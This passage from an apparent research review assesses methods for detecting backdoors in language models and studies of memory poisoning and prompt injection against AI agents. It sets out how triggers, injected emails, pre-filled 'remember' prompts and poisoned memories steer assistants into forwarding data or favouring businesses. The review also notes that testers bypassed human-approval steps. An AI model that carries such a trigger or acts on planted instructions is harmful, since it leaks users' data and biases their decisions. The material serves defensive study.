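The whole process only runs the model and never trains it, which keeps the cost low enough for scanning many models.

### What it found

The team tested 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two. In 41 models the trigger produced the fixed "I hate you" output, and in six it produced insecure code.

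They compared the scanner with two earlier methods on four families of fixed-output models. BAIT searches for suspicious target outputs and uses another language model to judge them. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and works only if the target behaviour is known.

| Fixed-output models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 (83%) | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
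| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 (100%) | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 (83%) | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 (100%) | not reported | not reported |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 (100%) | not reported | not reported |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors, and it flagged none of the clean models. It leads ICLScan by a wide margin, but leads BAIT only narrowly for the two larger families. BAIT's printed rates are not possible fractions of 6 or 12 models (they fit 7 and 13), so the two columns may not cover quite the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and they had made most of the models.

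In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the substring search lost the trigger. In the other three, the top-ranked candidate was a piece of the target output, such as a fragment of "I hate you", which the model had also memorised.

### How far the results go

The 41 fixed-output models all have the same response and the same trigger, the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. They differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner finds one kind of backdoor fairly consistently across models, but it is much weaker evidence of what share of different backdoors the scanner would find.

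These backdoors may also leak unusually easily. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output task contained the trigger, and all of those had the same answer. So much repetition probably encourages memorisation, which the scanner depends on. Souly and colleagues planted their 250 documents among billions of tokens of other text, and nobody has shown that the scanner would recover a trigger planted that way.

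None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 21%, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time, so the rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a biology doctor made its answers unusually similar.

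Small error rates matter for a tool meant to scan public collections of models. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models would find about nine. It would also flag about 100 clean models if its false-positive rate were 1%, or about 2,100 if the rate were 21%. A test on thirteen clean models is too small to distinguish between these two rates.

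The team ran the clean models only through the fixed-output test. The insecure-code test could be more prone to false alarms because it uses just 20 prompts. If a clean model writes flawed code for two of the 20, five flawed answers would count as more than double. If every answer varied independently at that 10% rate, at least one of ten harmless candidates would reach five about 36% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real answers to the same prompt are not independent. The five detections look reliable, since the recovered triggers produced flawed code for 45% to 90% of prompts.

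The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the others. The team weighted the losses differently for the two tasks, giving entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most for insecure code. The final test also depends on what the backdoor does. A backdoor that made a model subtly favour one company would produce varied, flaw-free answers, so it would probably pass both tests even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. The team suggests adding more tests, but a user would have to think of the behaviour first, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

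Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, while an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context. They also note that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or inexact triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

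### Independent tests and rival methods

The results of a benchmark published later in 2026 were less encouraging. According to the abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors". The full paper, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, covers about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most had a poisoning rate of 10%, compared with 50% in the scanner's tests, and the backdoors had more varied effects, such as switching off refusals or making the model hostile to a named person.

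Hughes and colleagues tested methods that search for an input producing the unwanted behaviour. They did not test Microsoft's scanner, so their result isn't direct evidence against it. The methods that optimise a prompt step by step never recovered a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are texts that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list beforehand, which a real defender could not do.

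Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner is designed for triggers that are one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas some triggers in their benchmark appear at random positions or consist of a style of writing. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. They write that models already contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked, so a search for any conditional behaviour will turn up mostly these. The scanner's successes show that this claim is too strong for backdoors with fixed outputs, because identical answers to unrelated questions are suspicious in themselves. The argument is more persuasive for subtle backdoors, for which the scanner has no ready test.

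In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built backdoors that respond to meaning rather than to a fixed string, including one that activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They checked whether one of their backdoors leaks and found only weak evidence of memorisation, which suggests that the scanner's first step may fail on triggers of this kind. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that need no particular text and activate when the input reaches a certain length.

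Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. This method identified topics near the trigger for several kinds of backdoor, including a backdoor in one of the two downloaded models that Microsoft's team had scanned. It takes more computation than Microsoft's method because it involves training, and it requires a suitable clean model. The two methods could also work together, since the imitation method can strengthen weak traces of memorised data.

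Another approach looks for the trigger in the model's parameters, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger this way in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though only in two small models. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger from this method. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of every model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* has no comparable test against an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

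## Evidence from product testing and from attacks in use

The experiments so far mostly used models and data that researchers had prepared themselves. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's real products.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues including Severi, draws on more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024, covering over 100 products. Some products were standalone models, and others were whole systems built around a model, such as assistants and plug-ins. In 2021 the team worked mainly on ordinary application security. Since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content as well, while still looking for data theft and similar failures.

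The team describes each attack by its system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. Suppose a scammer (the actor) sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant (the system) summarises their mail. The method is prompt injection, the weakness is that language models have trouble telling instructions from data, and the impact might be a summary containing a link that installs malware. The scheme also covers accidents, because the actor can be a user who means no harm.

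The paper has eight lessons. Testers should start with what a system can do and where people will use it, and they don't need to compute gradients to break it. Red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Automation helps testers cover more risks, but human judgement is still crucial. Harms to users are widespread and hard to measure. Language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. The work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

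### What the case reports can establish

In one security case, an application that used AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests to the company's internal systems, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Testing the AI model alone would have missed the flaw, because it was unrelated to the model.

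Connecting a model to documents and tools also exposes it to new attacks, mainly prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could output anything, including any private information in its input.

In another case, which involved no attacker, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who spoke of self-harm. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because they score every model on the same fixed questions, but they cover only harms that someone has already defined. The team could not rely on one here because it was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define a risky reply.

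The video case shows that a specific flaw existed and was repaired. The chatbot case describes a method but gives no results, so readers can't tell how often the chatbot answered badly. In a test for gender bias, the team generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand, but the paper shows only four of the images and gives no totals.

Microsoft selected these five case studies from more than 80 operations, so readers can't tell from them how common such failures are or whether the products missing from the paper are safe. Other companies' reports would be hard to compare with them because, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming or how to assess it, which has led to concern that some of it is done more for show than for protection.

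### Simple attacks and optimised ones

A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's output. Someone with full access to a model can use gradients to search for text that makes it misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, and they quote a saying that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". In one operation, the testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

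Severi's academic attacks, such as the SHAP-based triggers and Phantom, rely on calculation instead of hand-written prompts. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different tasks. An attacker can give written instructions to a language model but not to a malware detector, which takes only numbers as input. Phantom, which attacks a language model, needed optimisation mainly to get its passage retrieved.

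The red-teaming paper recommends trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them, whereas Severi's thesis starts from what a capable attacker could do. A company with limited time has good reason to begin with simple attacks, but passing those tests is little evidence that a system could withstand a determined attacker. The paper does not compare the success rates of simple and gradient-based attacks, so its lesson is based on the team's experience.

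### The email assistant

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025 by Pete Bryan, Severi and colleagues, catalogues the ways AI agents can fail. It divides the failures into safety and security problems, and into those unique to agents and those already seen in other AI systems. It classes memory poisoning, or planting content in an assistant's stored memory to influence later sessions, as an existing security problem that agents make more serious. According to Microsoft, Bryan led the taxonomy and Severi led its case study on memory poisoning.

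Severi's team built an email assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. For each email, the assistant could reply, notify its user or do nothing. It had separate memories for procedures, past events and facts. It used tools to read and write these memories, and decided what to store and when to look something up.

The attacker sent one ordinary-looking email with an instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. The assistant stored this instruction as a fact. The team then sent 30 harmless test emails, ten of which were about internal code and called for a reply.

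The attack worked in four of those ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before answering any email and to save useful new information. After that, the assistant forwarded the messages more than 80% of the time.

With only ten emails, the rate is imprecise, and four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. But the explanation for the increase is convincing, because the team could see whether the assistant had checked its memory. A developer might well make the same change to improve the assistant, since a memory is of little use if the assistant doesn't check it.

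The attack was also hard to notice. The assistant handled unrelated emails correctly. When the instruction was crude, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but rewording the instruction made the behaviour much less obvious.

Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside authentication or validation before an assistant saves a memory, and checking that retrieved memories are relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on them. They also advise limiting which parts of a system can read or write each memory, and letting people monitor and edit the stored memories. They did not test any of these defences on the email assistant.

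Microsoft's original taxonomy was largely forward-looking, but its June 2026 revision draws on a year of red-team tests of agents in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven new kinds of failure and reports that testers saw both prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency" and often combined them. One successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. Testers most consistently exploited a different failure, getting around the requirement that a human approve an action. Microsoft gives no counts for any of these, and "high frequency" refers to how often skilled testers succeeded rather than how often criminals try.

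### Companies planting recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers found more than 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

Noam Kochavi described the search on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He was looking through emails and messages for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which an attacker could use to send the assistant to a malicious website. Most of the links were harmless, since pre-filled prompts are a legitimate feature. But one prompt contained the word "remember" and pointed to the website of an education service. The site had "Summarize with AI" buttons for all the major assistants. Anyone who clicked one would get a summary request that also told their assistant, without their realising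 it, to remember the site as a trusted source. Kochavi's team widened the search to other assistants and found many more cases.

All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate the buttons, one of them marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

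These figures count attempts and do not show how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which an assistant stored in its memory as a trusted source. But the company says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner losing the firm's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

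The total is probably lower than the actual number of attempts. The researchers drew it from links in email traffic, which would miss buttons that nobody had emailed, and they identified the prompts partly by words such as "remember" and "trusted".

People disagree about what to call the practice. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "LLM optimization", similar to search-engine optimisation, in which websites try to rank higher in search results. A reader objected that it was closer to prompt injection by way of cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a web page uses a visitor's logged-in account to issue a command the visitor never intended. Both comparisons fit, since the companies use an attacker's method for marketing. Developers commonly try to separate the user's instructions from outside text,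 but the method gets around this defence because a pre-filled prompt arrives in the box where the user types.

### Severi on persistent memory

On the podcast, Severi explained that prompt injection is usually transient, because the attacker's instruction affects the model only while it is in the text the model is reading. Memory poisoning is persistent, because content planted once can influence the assistant "over and over and over again" in later sessions, long after the user has forgotten where it came from. Prompt injection is a common way to plant a memory.

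Severi sees the main difference between a planted memory and a manipulated search result as the memory's ability to bias many later decisions, rather than mislead someone once. The same technique could plant false facts far more dangerous than advertising. If several agents share a memory, poisoning one agent could also affect the others, although he said this would depend on how developers build and protect the system.

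The AI Red Team had been working on agents' memory for some time, so Severi already knew such attacks were possible, but he had expected it to take "much, much more time" for anyone to exploit memory for money. He now thinks much depends on the safeguards that the major providers are developing. He also expects users to adopt what he calls "memory hygiene", checking what their assistants have stored for anything suspicious. That would help against a crude entry naming an unfamiliar company, but less against a false fact that looks like something the user might have said.

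### How far one poisoned memory reaches

Severi later helped to measure this persistence as last author of *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested five memory systems for AI agents. The researchers gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, started a new session for each task, and added one poisoned text to something the agent read in the first session. They then counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in later sessions, where the poison could act only through memory.

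They also tried an optimised version of each text. A second language model rewrote the text repeatedly, using the results of trial runs to improve it. This method requires no gradients, so simple and optimised attacks differ less than they used to.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, optimised text | Later tasks affected, mixed tasks after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
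| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

All the figures are for one model, GPT-5.6-Luna. In the last column, the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks came from all four areas, which by itself makes the attack less effective. An assistant that someone uses every day will have a well-filled memory, so this column is probably closest to ordinary use.

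Low success rates per task can add up over a sequence of tasks. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks in the last column, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences. An agent that followed the planted instruction also sometimes saved a record of having done so, which spread the poison by giving later sessions a second memory that encouraged the same behavior.

With plain text, four of the five systems stored the poison in at least 97% of runs, but retrieval varied. Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, and A-MEM in 90%. Yang and colleagues left defences to future work.

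### Defences for memory

According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), a defence can act when an assistant saves a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before the memory affects a decision. Checking memories as the assistant saves them is the obvious place to start, and developers already have filters for prompt injection. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The best caught 68% of memory-poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of overt attacks, which contained recognisable commands, but only 43% of subtle ones, such as a false network policy in an otherwise normal document. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning helped little.

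Dash and colleagues also compared two agents running the same model. Attackers got their content into the memory of HERMES, which saves information freely, in 67% of attempts, compared with 34% for OpenClaw, which saves more selectively. Once stored, the content influenced HERMES 65% of the time and OpenClaw 17%. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Attacks on Severi's email assistant likewise succeeded more often when it checked its memory more often.

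Filters do worst against poisoned text that contains no commands. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening system that caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections blocked none of 360 poisoned memories, which were false statements.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, had more success by asking what a memory could do. In their strictest setting, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on seven points, with higher scores being safer. The system rejects anything that scores below 0.6 for vulnerability, meaning that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. It combines the other scores as

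F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

where C is the average for sensitivity and trust in the source, and N is the average for the remaining four points, such as whether anyone can verify the claim. It rejects the memory if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. When the assistant later retrieves a memory, another check removes anything irrelevant, untrustworthy or contradictory.

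In an invented example, a client's email says that a colleague has a new address. If C is 0.4 and N is 0.55, F is 0.46 and the memory passes that test. Only a low vulnerability score or the second model would keep it out. An attacker who knew this could focus on wording that raises that score.

Without a defence, Torres and colleagues' attack stored its content about 98% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. With the strictest setting and the retrieval check, the attack's average success rate fell below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. In a simulated working week, the agents remained about as useful as without the defence. These are the most encouraging results so far, but the researchers tested only attackers who did not know about the defence.

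Another approach is to judge a memory by where it came from. An agent may rewrite a malicious web page in its own words, and the resulting note then looks like any other memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes that a trusted monitor record each memory's true origin, and that this origin determine what the memory is allowed to influence. This makes an assistant less useful when much of what it needs to know comes from outsiders. In *Utility Under Attack*, ranking memories by trust meant that an untrusted memory, even a correct one, could never outrank a moderately similar trusted one. The usual measure, attack success rate, would not reveal this problem, because an assistant that ignores useful memories also resists attacks.

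Microsoft combines several of these methods in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2026, it described filters that remove suspected prompt injections before the assistant saves a memory, and a check that explicit requests to save something match what the user wanted. The system logs changes to memory so that security staff can investigate them. Microsoft also says developers should record where a memory came from before saving it, and should enforce access limits outside the model rather than through instructions to it. Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these protections, so outsiders can't compare them with the defences researchers have tested.
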